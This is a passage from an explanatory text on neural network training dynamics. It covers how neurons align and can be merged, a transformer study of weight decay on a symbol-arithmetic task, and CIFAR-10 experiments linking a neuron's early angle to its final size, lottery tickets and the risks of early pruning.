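The overview's experiments show a link between merging and performance in transformers, the networks behind language models. In one task, the network reads a number and two symbols, each standing for adding or subtracting a fixed amount. It trains on 14 of the 16 ordered pairs of symbols and is tested on the other two. Networks with large starting weights memorised the training examples. As the starting weights became smaller, the networks began to solve the unseen pairs, and their weight vectors became more similar.

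In their weight decay paper, Xu and colleagues trained a two-layer transformer on this task twice from identical starting weights, once with strong weight decay and once without. With weight decay, the weight vectors in the attention layers lined up and accuracy on the unseen pairs was much higher. However, weight decay also made the weights much smaller, so two runs can't establish that this alignment caused the improvement. The attention matrices measured are also linear, with no ReLU and no boundary hyperplanes, so the cones can't explain why their rows align.

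### Which neurons grow large

An aligned group can still contain neurons of very different sizes. Pinson (2026), in *It’s not a Lottery, it’s a Race*, studies what determines those sizes in two-class problems. If a neuron's weight vector is at an angle δ to D, the product of the lengths of its incoming and outgoing weights grows roughly like exp(|D| cos δ · t), where t is time scaled by the learning rate. Neurons closely aligned with D grow first and reduce the errors, which leaves little gradient for the rest.

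That formula treats δ as constant, which overstates the advantage of aligned neurons within a group. In the exact solution for |a| = |w|, this advantage levels off at a fixed ratio. The gap can keep widening only between neurons with different D, such as neurons in different cones.

The experiments used small greyscale photographs from the CIFAR-10 collection. One class contained aeroplanes and cats, and the other contained cars and birds. Pinson trained 250 neurons using SGD with momentum, which adds part of the previous step to each new one.

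With 200 images and very small starting weights, the loss stayed flat for a long time before it fell. After training, Pinson merged neurons whose full sets of weights had a cosine similarity of at least 0.999 (an angle of at most about 2.6°). This reduced the effective width by 40%, to 150 neurons, and raised the loss by only 0.1%. The reduction in width was much smaller than in the simple examples with two or three directions.

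With a more conventional starting standard deviation of 0.01, the flat period disappeared and neurons could no longer merge without affecting the loss. The same was true with 2,000 images, although the neurons aligned more strongly than with 200.

The relative sizes of the weights may contribute to this. With 1,024 inputs, a neuron's input weight vector starts with a length of about 0.32, while its two output weights together have a length of only about 0.014. Kunin and colleagues found that neurons turn slowly from this kind of start. Reducing all the starting weights shrinks the difference between the two squared lengths, which is about 0.1 here.

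In the run with very small weights, a neuron's angle to D just before the loss fell predicted its final size very well, and even its starting angle helped predict it. The relation was weaker but still visible with larger weights and more images. Pinson uses this relation to explain lottery tickets, small parts of a wide network that train about as well on their own as the whole network if they keep their original starting weights. In this explanation, the tickets are made up of neurons that happened to start near a useful direction.

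Pruning removes neurons or weights that seem unimportant, often judging them by their size. Pinson's results suggest that pruning this way too early is risky. In a simpler experiment with four clusters of points at different distances from the origin, four groups of neurons aligned at different speeds, and the loss fell in four steps. A neuron that is still small after the first drop may belong to a group that becomes important later. In the photograph experiments, too, the neurons for one class developed slightly more slowly than those for the other. Biases and errors also change once the fit begins, so a neuron that first pointed in an unhelpful direction may become useful.
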